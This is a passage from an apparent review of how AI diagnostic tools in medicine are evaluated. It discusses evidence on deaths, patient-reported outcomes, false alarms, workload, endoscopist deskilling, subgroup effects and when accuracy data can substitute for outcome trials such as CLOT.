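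A change in record-keeping could lower the death rate among flagged patients without saving anyone. If 1,000 patients reach the high-risk threshold and 231 die, the death rate is 23.1%. If staff then start measuring vital signs more often, another 242 patients might briefly cross the threshold and recover. With the same 231 deaths among 1,242 patients, the rate falls to 18.6%. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole New Jersey result, but a study that counts deaths only among flagged patients could be distorted in this way. Counting deaths among all patients would avoid the problem.

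### Better comparisons without randomisation

The internal medicine review describes a before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a sepsis alert in two American emergency departments, with 6,217 patients. The study used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the alert, allowing for the season, long-term trends and how ill patients were. Deaths in hospital were an estimated 1.9 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been (0.3 to 3.5). But no model of past trends can separate the alert's effect from that of another improvement that began in the same month.

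When hospitals introduce an alert at different times, those already using it can be compared with those not yet using it over the same period. One such study covered 19 American hospitals, where specially trained nurses monitored the risk scores remotely and called local teams. Of 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, 15,487 were at hospitals already using the system. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at those hospitals (10% to 22%). The comparison rules out a trend that affected every hospital equally, but the hospitals that started first may also have had better computer systems or more staff.

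A third study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom an alert called TREWS had flagged at five hospitals. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. All these patients had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones. Clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed shift, when patients would do better anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. They may also respond faster to the sickest patients, which would hide some of the benefit. The review rated this study at serious risk of bias and the other two at moderate risk.

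A non-randomised study can still have a control group. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes one such study, of 2,740 patients in four hospital units. The software created alerts for both groups, but staff saw them for only one. With so few units, the effect of a good nursing team in one of them could be mistaken for an effect of the software.

A stronger comparison is between patients just below and just above the alert threshold, a method known as regression discontinuity. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used it to study the Epic index in four general medicine units. If an alert fires at a score of 60, patients whose highest score is 59 are almost as ill as those whose highest score is 60, but only the second group triggers it. A sudden difference in outcomes at 60 is therefore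 probably an effect of the alert. The New Jersey hospitals set their red alert at 60, so their data might support such an analysis. The result would apply to patients near the threshold, but not to those far above it, who may have the most to gain or be beyond help.

### How much of the evidence on deaths is randomised

The internal medicine review found nine studies, six of them randomised, published between 2020 and 2025, in which clinicians used an AI system with real patients or test cases. Four of the nine reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four, the Taiwanese ECG trial, was randomised. The other three included 78% of the patients in the four studies. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for process outcomes and low for outcomes that matter to patients.

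The review does not include CONCERN, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*). Adding CONCERN and the New Jersey study changes the balance considerably.

| Alert | Comparison | Patients or stays | Deaths with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomised** | | | |
| Heart trace, risk of death | Individual patients | 15,965 | 3.6%, against 4.3% |
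| Heart trace, low ejection fraction | Individual patients | 13,631 | 4.3%, against 4.5% |
| CONCERN | Hospital units | 60,893 | 0.55%, against 0.95% |
| **Not randomised** | | | |
| Remote monitoring by nurses | Hospitals with and without it | 43,949 | Risk 16% lower |
| TREWS | Fast and slow responses | 6,877 | 3.3 points lower |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | 6,217 | 1.9 points lower |
| Epic Deterioration Index, New Jersey | Before and after | 23,132 | 18.6%, against 23.1% |

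Slightly more than half of the patients or stays in the table come from randomised trials, but two-thirds of those are from CONCERN. The death rates cover different periods and kinds of patient, so the table cannot show which alert works best.

Heart disease has more randomised trials, but few measured what eventually happened to patients. Only three of the 31 trials in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* had what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint as their main measure. These three included about 38,000 of the review's 1.7 million patients, roughly 2%. Most of the other patients were in a single British trial of AI stethoscopes, which measured new diagnoses of heart failure and found no significant increase.

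One of the three is the Taiwanese heart-trace trial. Another tested AI that guides a procedure for atrial fibrillation, which is treatment rather than diagnosis. The third was a cluster-randomised trial in China that compared hospitals with and without an AI system to support decisions about stroke care. It included 21,603 people with stroke, and its main measure was a new stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease within three months. The rate of these events was 26% lower with AI (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93).

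The reviewers combined the Chinese trial with two much smaller ones and again found 26% fewer major cardiovascular events, or 11 fewer per 1,000 patients. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low, and the result lost statistical significance when they left out any one trial. This loss of significance matters less than it may seem to, because their method allows for differences between trials and, with only two trials left, produces very wide confidence intervals almost regardless of the results. The Chinese trial's result is significant on its own, so the case for this system depends mainly on whether another large trial finds the same effect.

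## Effects on quality of life, workload and clinicians' skills

A diagnostic tool has many effects that a count of deaths leaves out. Most people who have an AI-assisted test would live just as long without it, but some of them will go through weeks of worry, an extra scan or a biopsy. Clinicians may gain or lose time, and may gradually become worse at working without the software.

### How quality of life becomes a number

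Researchers measure quality of life with questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. One of the most widely used, the EQ-5D, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In its three-level version, patients report no problems, some problems or severe problems with each, which allows 243 combinations of answers. A set of values for the patient's country converts each combination into a single number called a utility, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as being dead.

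Multiplying utility by time gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Four years at a utility of 0.75 are worth three QALYs, the same as three years in full health. Researchers can use QALYs to compare a longer life for a few people with a short spell of anxiety for many.

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, and five of them live a year longer at a utility of 0.8, which is a gain of four QALYs. The tool also causes 495 false alarms, each lowering a person's utility by 0.1 until the worry passes.

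| How long the worry lasts | QALYs lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.0 | 3.0 gained |
| One month | 4.1 | 0.1 lost |
| Six months | 24.8 | 20.8 lost |

Whether this tool does more good than harm depends on how long people worry, and a single questionnaire after three months would miss worry that lasted only a month. The calculation also assumes that the worry of hundreds of people can cancel out extra years of life for five others. Not everyone would accept this assumption, so a trial should report the two effects separately as well as the total.

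Average scores can also hide this worry. While all 495 people are anxious, the average utility of the 10,000 falls by only 0.005. *Individual-level quality-of-life changes are common after aneurysm screening in women* (Schildt, Vasankari and colleagues, 2026) studied 108 Finnish smokers screened for brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery that can burst. Average EQ-5D scores did not change significantly after three months, but 11 of 91 women had worsened by more than 0.074, the smallest change the study treated as important to a patient, and nine had improved by more than that. The study had no unscreened group, so these changes may be ordinary variation in people's health. A randomised trial could test this by comparing how many people worsen in each arm.

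### How rarely trials ask patients

*The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials of artificial intelligence* (Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2023) examined 627 registered trials of AI health technologies. Only 152 (24%) planned to use a patient-reported or usability measure. That figure overstates how often researchers planned to ask patients about their health, because it also counts ratings of how easy an app is to use. Such measures were most common in trials of smart devices and in musculoskeletal and mental health. Among the trials without them, the most common field was digestive health, which includes colonoscopy.

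The share rose but remained below the share for clinical trials in general. The search ended in September 2022, and nobody seems to have published a newer count across all fields of medicine. In heart disease, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 trials published up to November 2024 and found none that had used patient-reported outcomes. One was the Taiwanese trial of the mortality alert. Its results suggest that more patients survived with the alert, but do not show how well the survivors felt or whether the extra intensive care left some of them worse off.

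### The psychological effect of a false alarm

A false alarm probably feels much the same whether a radiologist or a program caused it, so older research on mammography is relevant to AI. In *Psychosocial consequences among women with false-positive results after mammography screening in Norway*, Solbjør, Forsmo and colleagues (2018) sent women a questionnaire with their recall letter and again one and six months after the screening result. The table shows how many points higher these women scored for anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 18, than women with a normal result.

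| | With the recall letter | After one month | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Breast cancer | 2.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

When the letter arrived, none of these women knew whether they had cancer, and the two groups were about equally anxious. After six months, the women with a false alarm had lost most of their extra anxiety, but they still differed significantly from women with normal results on two scales, one about examining their own breasts and one about changes in their outlook on life. The researchers write in their abstract that anxiety at six months did not differ significantly between women with a false alarm and women with cancer, but their table shows that it did (p = 0.003). Only 43% of the recalled women answered the first questionnaire, and those who answered may have been more or less worried than the rest.

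Other studies found longer effects. For *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (1990), Gram, Lund and Slenker interviewed 126 Norwegian women who had a false alarm and 152 who had a normal result. After 18 months, 29% of the women with a false alarm were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of the others. Seven women called the false alarm the worst thing that had ever happened to them, and eight of the 30 who had a biopsy had breast pain. But most looked back on the false alarm as one of many minor stresses, and their overall quality of life was the same as that of the women with a normal result.

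The Danish study *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening mammography* (2013) recruited 454 women with abnormal mammograms. It reported that women with false positives still had more negative psychosocial effects after three years than women with normal results.

Faster test results may not do much to reduce patients' distress. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015), in *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, followed 272 Danish women who had false-positive mammograms. Distress faded after doctors ruled out cancer, but it did not differ significantly between women who had waited months for the all-clear and those who received it at the recall visit. A developer who claims that quicker AI results spare patients lasting distress would need evidence of that effect.

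The choice of questionnaire partly explains why studies disagree. General questionnaires about anxiety and depression usually detect little effect from a false alarm, while questionnaires specific to breast cancer do detect one. A woman can sleep and work normally and still dread her next mammogram. Lung screening has the same problem. *Screening for lung cancer* pooled three trials and found almost no difference in anxiety between people offered scans and people who were not. However, *Validation of the psychosocial consequences of screening in lung cancer questionnaire* notes that only one of the four trials to study psychological effects used a questionnaire specific to lung screening. An AI trial should therefore include a general questionnaire to calculate QALYs and a specific one to detect worry about the disease.

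### Repeat tests and incidental findings

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over years of screening. Norway invites women to about ten mammograms between the ages of 50 and 69. If 2.6% of women have a false alarm at each screening and the results are independent, about 23% (1 − 0.974¹⁰) will have at least one. Solbjør and colleagues cite the same figure for the actual programme.

Some women stop attending screening after a false alarm. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings, in which 77% of women returned after a correct all-clear and 61% after a false alarm that led to an early repeat test. In another study, attendance fell by only about 3%, but women who did not return had about three times the odds of an interval cancer. Part of that difference follows from the definition of an interval cancer, because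 screening cannot detect a cancer in someone who doesn't attend. In the 1990 interviews, 98% of women with a false alarm said they would attend again, so a trial should record whether people return as well as whether they intend to.

Scans also reveal abnormalities they were not meant to detect. The Finnish aneurysm scans showed small, harmless-looking brain tumours in two women, one of whom already knew about hers. The abnormalities a scan is meant to detect can also be a burden. Surgeons eventually operated on one woman's aneurysm, which was only 2 mm wide, because knowing about it distressed her so much. Many other patients with a small abnormality have years of repeat scans or, after polyp removal, repeat colonoscopies. Each of these detections counts as a correct result in accuracy figures, however many appointments follow.

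AI can search old scans for incidental findings. In one American trial that Hadida Barzilai and colleagues include, software looked for calcium in the heart's arteries on chest scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. When the researchers notified clinicians, 51.2% of patients had a prescription for statins, which lower cholesterol, compared with 6.9% under usual care. Tests for coronary artery disease were also more common, at 15.1% compared with 2.3%. Statins prevent heart attacks over years, so the extra tests and any side effects come well before most of the benefit.

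AI can also spare patients an invasive test. In a Chinese trial in the same review, software estimated blood flow from a heart scan. The share of patients who had an invasive examination of their arteries but turned out to have no serious blockage was 28.3% with the software and 46.2% with standard care.

### Whether accuracy saves work

Jongsma, Sand and Milota (2023), in *Why we should not mistake accuracy of medical AI for efficiency*, argue that researchers often present accurate AI as if it would automatically reduce workload. Staff need new skills to use the software and take on new responsibilities, and other people have to install and maintain it. Jongsma and colleagues also warn that early time savings can turn into extra work later. Their article is a commentary and does not measure these effects, which trials can do.

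| Measure | What to record | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Minutes from opening an image to signing the report | Later discussion of doubtful marks |
| Referrals | Scans and appointments per 1,000 patients | Whether those patients needed them |
| Queues | Days from request to appointment | Delays for patients outside the trial |
| Staff time | Hours worked in each job | Training, technical support and checking |
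| Cost per patient | All care over a set period, at standard prices | Costs that fall on the patient |

Accuracy and efficiency sometimes improve together. An American trial in the cardiovascular review compared initial measurements of heart function by AI with those by sonographers, the specialists who perform ultrasound scans. Cardiologists, who did not know which they were checking, substantially changed 16.8% of the AI measurements and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The software also saved time for both professions. In MASAI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but their hours of work may have fallen by less if the cases that still need two readers take longer.

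In other cases, a better test creates work elsewhere. In the trial of the heart-trace tool for low ejection fraction, 49.6% of patients with a positive AI result had an ultrasound scan when their doctor saw the result, compared with 38.1% when the doctor did not. New diagnoses were also more common when the doctor saw the result (19.5% compared with 14.5%). That is about 12 more scans and five more diagnoses per 100 patients with a positive result, which is a reasonable use of scans if the hospital has the capacity to do them.

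When a scanning department is close to capacity, a few extra referrals can greatly lengthen the queue. In a simple queueing model, where requests arrive at random and scans vary randomly in length, the average time from request to completed scan is 1 ÷ (capacity − demand). For a department that can do 20 scans a day, that average is half a day with 18 requests a day, one day with 19, and two days with 19.5. An AI tool that raised requests from 18 to 19 a day would double the delay for everyone, including patients the tool never assessed. A trial that randomises individual patients would miss much of this harm, because both arms wait in the same queue.

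Clinicians may also tire of the software. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. In their first three procedures of the day, doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 49.9% of patients with AI and 39.4% without it. In later procedures, the figures were 39.9% and 40.9%. Detection fell only with AI, which differences between patients scheduled earlier and later in the day would not easily explain. A trial that recruited only in the mornings would overestimate the software's benefit over a full day.

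### Cost per patient

An economic analysis divides the extra cost of a tool by the extra QALYs it produces. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the heart-trace tool costs an extra $386 and adds 0.014 QALYs per patient, which is $27,858 per QALY. American analysts often accept costs of $50,000 to $100,000 per QALY, so the tool looks like good value.

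However, the health gain is a modelled estimate, because the underlying trial measured diagnoses. A gain of 0.014 QALYs is about five days of full health per patient, or 14 QALYs per 1,000 patients. The trial found about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If those diagnoses account for the whole gain, each adds almost three years of full health. That is a lot for a disease that doctors might have found later anyway, and a smaller benefit would raise the cost per QALY proportionally.

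The trial of the Taiwanese alert measured deaths directly, so an economic analysis can rely less on assumptions. The trial's registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2021), also included plans to record heart drugs, blood tests and cardiac examinations, all of which affect costs. Hsieh, Lin and colleagues published an economic analysis of the alert in June 2025. Any estimate of the cost per death avoided will be uncertain because the trial's estimate of deaths avoided is uncertain. If the alert added $100 to the cost of each patient's care, seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients would mean about $14,000 per death avoided. That figure would be about $7,700 at one end of the trial's confidence interval and more than $100,000 at the other.

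### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

Doctors who routinely use AI to find polyps may get worse at finding them without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill, known as deskilling, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, had each done more than 2,000.

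| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less attentive without it.

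The AI-free days were a random sample of days after AI was introduced, but the researchers did not randomise patients between the earlier and later periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed appointments for patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were also slightly younger, and the researchers adjusted for age using only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, which may not remove the whole effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds that the season or a trend over time could be responsible.

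The third column of the table partly supports this objection. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection should have been lower than before on AI days too, and it was, although this difference could be due to chance. But loss of skill would produce the same pattern if the software made up for only part of it. The fall was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that those rates might have dropped anyway. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring for patients.

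If the loss of skill is real, it affects how to interpret many other trials. Contamination, as in the AI Consult trial, can hide a tool's benefit, but loss of skill could exaggerate it. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors who have come to rely on AI could perform the control procedures less well than doctors in ordinary care would. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this might explain part of the 8-point gain in adenoma detection in a review of 20 randomised trials.

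### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the three phases. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment the rates in the first and last phases were almost equal.

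For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after a period of using AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland. However, the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may wear off once doctors work unaided again. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

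*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years and found no decline in unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the software. The editorial also attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced doctors, although the Polish study included only experienced ones.

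A letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the Japanese doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the study did not randomise patients. Invasive cancers are also usually hard to overlook, so differences between the patients seem a more likely explanation than doctors missing half of the cancers when using AI.

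### How a trial could measure lost skills

A short trial compares doctors with and without AI while both groups still have the skills they learned before AI. Loss of skill may appear only after years of use, or when a generation that trained with AI has to work without it. A missed adenoma also takes years to become a cancer. A trial therefore needs long follow-up. It also needs a control group that continues to work without AI, because doctors' skills change with experience anyway.

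A trial to test whether AI erodes doctors' skills could randomise whole clinics and measure how well each doctor detects polyps without AI before it starts. Both arms would have some randomly chosen AI-free days each year. A wider gap between the arms on those days than before the trial would suggest lost skill. Doctors could also review the same recorded colonoscopies, in which experts had already identified the polyps, so that changes in the patients could not affect the result. The trial should include trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but it included only six endoscopists and did not randomise them.

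Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable. If AI raises detection from 28% to 31% but unaided detection falls to 22%, patients benefit overall as long as the software is on for more than two-thirds of procedures, because the gain of three percentage points when it is on is half the loss when it is off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* about the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the examination. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate monitoring of performance with and without it.

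### Results for different groups of patients

Average results can hide harm to a minority of patients. Suppose that 1,000 of 9,900 healthy people belong to a group whose scans the software interprets poorly. If it wrongly flags 14% of them and 4% of the rest, its overall specificity is 95%, but people in the smaller group are 3.5 times as likely to have a false alarm. Trials should therefore report false alarms, further tests, quality of life and health outcomes by age, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics that could plausibly affect the result, and researchers should choose these groups in advance.

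They should also compare the sizes of the effects directly. In the Polish study, unaided detection fell by 6.7 points in women under 60 (0.6 to 12.8) and by 8.1 points in older women (from a fall of 16.5 to a rise of 0.3). The fall was larger in the older women, although only the result for younger women was statistically significant. Someone who looked just at significance would wrongly conclude that detection had fallen only in younger women.

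Missing questionnaires can also distort these comparisons. In the Finnish aneurysm study, women who did not return the three-month questionnaire were younger than those who did. If the people a tool harms most are also the least likely to reply, their group will appear to have done better than it did. Trials should therefore report each group's response rate alongside its scores.

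## When accuracy data are enough and when a trial is needed

A trial that measures deaths, how patients say they feel and doctors' skills over several years takes too much money and staff to run for every tool. Few tools have had even a registered trial. The medical reference service epocrates describes a recent census of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. The census linked only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial and found peer-reviewed results for 12. Most of the devices had reached the market by a route that requires the manufacturer to show only that its product is much like one already on sale.

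### The case against requiring a trial for every tool

Some tools do the same job as an existing test. For example, software may measure the heart's pumping as accurately as a specialist does. Doctors already know from treatment trials what to do with that measurement, so an outcome trial of the software would take years to show again that the treatment works. Few people object when hospitals replace scanners and laboratory machines without such trials.

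A trial may also be unable to answer the question. In the opening example, the better tool found 10 extra cases among 10,000 people. Even if finding them saved lives, the difference in deaths would be so small that a trial would need millions of people to detect it. A smaller trial would probably find no significant difference, and many readers would conclude that the tool was useless. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* adds that patients' outcomes take a long time to appear, and that the technology has often changed by the time the trial ends. Meanwhile, patients in the control group may miss a diagnosis that would have helped them.

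These are good reasons not to require a trial for every tool, but they do not show which tools can do without one. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit convened by the journal JAMA, describes considerable debate about which tools need an evaluation of their health effects and who should carry it out.

### The rule of Lord, Irwig and Simes

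Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes proposed a rule in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2006 for deciding when a new diagnostic test needs a trial. Existing treatment trials enrolled patients whose disease the old test had found. If the new test finds the same kind of disease, the results of those trials still apply and accuracy data can be enough. If it finds a different kind, a trial is needed to find out whether treatment helps those patients.

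Accuracy data are usually enough when a new test is about as sensitive as the old one and is either safer or causes fewer false alarms. A more sensitive test also finds patients whom the old test would have missed. Accuracy data are then enough only if these extra patients have the same range of disease as the patients in trials of the treatment, or if the treatment works about equally well across the whole range.

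Two tests with equal sensitivity can find different patients. If radiologists and a program each detect 80 of 100 cancers, but only 65 of these are the same, the program finds 15 cancers that the radiologists miss, and those 15 may be of a different kind. Researchers have to apply both tests to the same people to find out which cancers each test detects and whether they differ in kind.

*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, a 2012 paper by the same three researchers and others, turns the rule into checkable assumptions. The extra patients must be at high enough risk to need treatment, and treatment must reduce that risk by about the same proportion as in the earlier trials. The benefit must also outweigh the harm to people with false alarms. Its example is MRI scans that show spots of breast cancer invisible on other images. Women with these spots often have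 more extensive surgery, but the researchers were not sure that the larger operation helped. They wanted evidence that these women had a higher risk of the cancer returning, and that the benefit of more surgery was similar whatever the extent of the disease.

Whether accuracy data are enough can also depend on how a study defines the disease. In *Target practice*, Lord, Staub and colleagues (2011) discuss how to choose a clinically relevant definition. Colonoscopy software with a high sensitivity for polyps of all sizes combined may not have a high sensitivity for the advanced adenomas that matter most.

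### When accuracy data are not enough

One reason the rule may require a trial is that a test can detect milder disease. In LOOP, for example, the recorders found mostly brief episodes of atrial fibrillation, and the extra treatment did not significantly reduce strokes.

AI can also create categories of patient that treatment trials have never studied. The Taiwanese heart-trace alert identified people at high risk of dying from any cause, and there is no specific drug for that risk. Even if the alert had been perfectly accurate, researchers could not have used its accuracy to estimate how many deaths it would prevent, because that depended on what doctors chose to do for such a varied group.

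The rule also depends on clinicians responding to the new test as they did to the old one. The clinical officers who used AI Consult often ignored good advice, and doctors who trust a program too much may follow its bad advice. If a tool changes how clinicians behave, accuracy data and the treatment trials together don't measure its full effect.

### Estimating deaths from linked evidence

Linked evidence combines accuracy data with separate treatment trials to estimate a test's effect on patients. In the opening example, the better tool finds 10 extra cases per 10,000 people tested. If treatment cuts these patients' risk of death from 20% to 15%, the tool prevents 10 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people tested, or one per 20,000. If half of the extra cases are overdiagnosed, only five people can benefit, and the estimate falls to 0.25 deaths per 10,000.

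The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Deaths avoided per 10,000 people tested |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.50 |
| The tool finds 8 extra cases instead of 10 | 0.40 |
| Half of the extra cases are overdiagnosed | 0.25 |
| The extra cases are milder, and treatment cuts the risk of death from 8% to 6% | 0.20 |
| Doctors treat only a quarter of the extra cases | 0.13 |
| Treatment does not help the extra cases | 0 |

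The estimate is the product of these quantities, so halving any one of them halves the result. An accuracy study can count the extra cases directly, but the fall in risk from 20% to 15% comes from trials of patients whom the old test found. Nobody has measured the benefit in the 10 people whom only the new tool finds, so the result depends mainly on the assumption that treatment helps them just as much. A trial of treatment in such patients would test this assumption with far fewer people than a trial of the tool itself, although doctors may be unwilling to leave a known disease untreated.

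False alarms can cancel the benefit. The better tool has the same specificity as the old one, so it causes no more false alarms. If the hospital instead found the 10 cases by lowering the old tool's threshold, and specificity fell to 90%, it would have 495 more false alarms. If one in 2,000 people with these false alarms died from a follow-up procedure, that would add about 0.25 deaths. This would cancel half of the original benefit, or all of it if half of the extra cases were overdiagnosed.

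*Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods of seven national organisations that assess medical tests. All seven prefer trials that directly compare patients' outcomes, but most warn that these are uncommon. When there are none, Britain's NICE links the evidence in a formal model, and its Australian counterpart sets out a written chain of argument. Germany's IQWiG may commission new research. The reviewers found no guidance on what to do when linked evidence and a direct trial conflict.

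*Systematic review of the effects of care provided* cites an analysis of a large sample of diagnostic trials, in which a test's effects on later tests and treatments did not correlate with its effects on patients' outcomes. Small trials measure both effects imprecisely, which could hide a correlation. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a change in care will produce a matching change in health.

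### The argument for an outcome trial

The argument for testing a tool in an outcome trial has five premises:

1. A tool is worth using only if it makes patients better off, or makes care cheaper or easier without making them worse off.
2. Its effect on patients depends on more than its accuracy.
3. Existing studies do not show what that effect will be.
4. A randomised comparison is the most reliable way to find out.
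5. The answer is worth the cost and the delay.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI diagnostic tools should help patients, or that accuracy alone does not achieve this. Existing studies are enough for some tools but not for others, and the Lord, Irwig and Simes rule helps to decide which. Most objections to trials concern whether randomisation is the best method and whether the results are worth the wait.

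### Cost and the CLOT trial

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran a large trial quickly by building it into the hospital's electronic records. The Children's Likelihood of Thrombosis (CLOT) trial tested a model that predicts which young patients will develop a blood clot in a vein (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023, *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*).

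When a doctor ordered a child's admission, the record system randomly assigned the admission to one of two arms without showing this to staff. The model recalculated the child's risk of a clot every day from data already in the record. If a child in the intervention arm had a risk of at least 2.5%, a blood specialist reviewed the case and, where appropriate, advised the child's doctors to start a drug that prevents clots. An ethics board waived individual consent because the trial posed minimal risk. In 15 months, the hospital randomised 17,838 admissions without significant external funding.

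The model was accurate in the control arm, where it flagged 86% of the patients who developed a clot and cleared 90% of the others. But clots occurred in 77 of 8,717 admissions (0.9%) in the intervention arm and 58 of 8,710 (0.7%) in the control arm, or 2.2 more per 1,000 with the model (confidence interval 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more). The increase may be due to chance, but the result rules out the benefit the researchers designed the trial to detect, about four fewer clots per 1,000.

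The model changed few children's treatment. Of the 974 high-risk admissions in the intervention arm, the specialists reviewed only 490, because they did not work on weekends or holidays. They recommended the drug in 287 cases, and doctors started it in 74 (25.8%). If the drug halved a 5% risk of a clot, treating those 74 patients would have prevented about two clots. Even if doctors had followed all 287 recommendations, the drug would have prevented about seven, still short of the reduction of about 30 that the trial's design required.

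The doctors worried about bleeding. Three of the 74 treated patients had minor bleeding and none had major bleeding, but 74 patients are too few to rule out a risk of rare, serious bleeding. The doctors' caution was also understandable because only about one in 19 high-risk patients in the control arm developed a clot.

In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023), Walker says that identifying why the approach failed would have been impossible without the trial. The hospital could have counted ignored recommendations without a control group, but it needed one to learn that the model had not reduced clots.

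CLOT shows that a trial can be cheap when the outcome occurs within days and hospital staff record it anyway. It does not solve the problem of follow-up in cancer screening, where deaths take years to occur and may happen far from the hospital that did the test.

### Delay can cost lives

If a tool works, some patients die during its trial who would have lived if every hospital had adopted it at once. But hospitals do not know beforehand which tools work. Suppose a tool will either prevent 10 deaths a year or cause 4, and a group of hospitals expects to use it for 10 years. The group can adopt the tool immediately, or it can run a two-year trial in which half of the patients have the tool, and then keep it only if it works. The table assumes that the trial gives the right answer.

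| Chance that the tool works | Average deaths prevented, immediate adoption | Average deaths prevented, trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 43 |
| 90% | 86 | 81 |

In this example, the trial saves more lives unless the tool has more than about a 78% chance of working. Such confidence may be justified when the Lord, Irwig and Simes rule is met. It is harder to justify otherwise, since accurate tools produced no clear benefit for patients in CLOT, LungIMPACT or the AI Consult trial. A trial also causes less delay when a hospital cannot install a tool everywhere at once, because some patients would have to wait anyway and can be chosen at random.

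### Routine data in place of a trial

Hospitals could be misled if they introduce a tool and use their ordinary records to check whether patients do better, as the CLOT trial shows. Vanderbilt's historical rate of clots was 10 per 1,000 admissions, and the rate in the intervention arm was 8.8, so a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the model cut clots by about 12%. But the control arm, treated over the same months without the model's advice, had only 6.7 per 1,000. The historical figure may have covered slightly different patients.

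Fosset, Pensier and colleagues are among the stronger critics of conventional trials of AI, but they agree in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) that monitoring alone cannot show what caused a change in patients' health. They add that a model can remain accurate after it has stopped helping anyone, for example because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. Routine data are still valuable for detecting new problems once a tool is in use and for collecting a randomised trial's outcomes cheaply.

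### Software is not a drug

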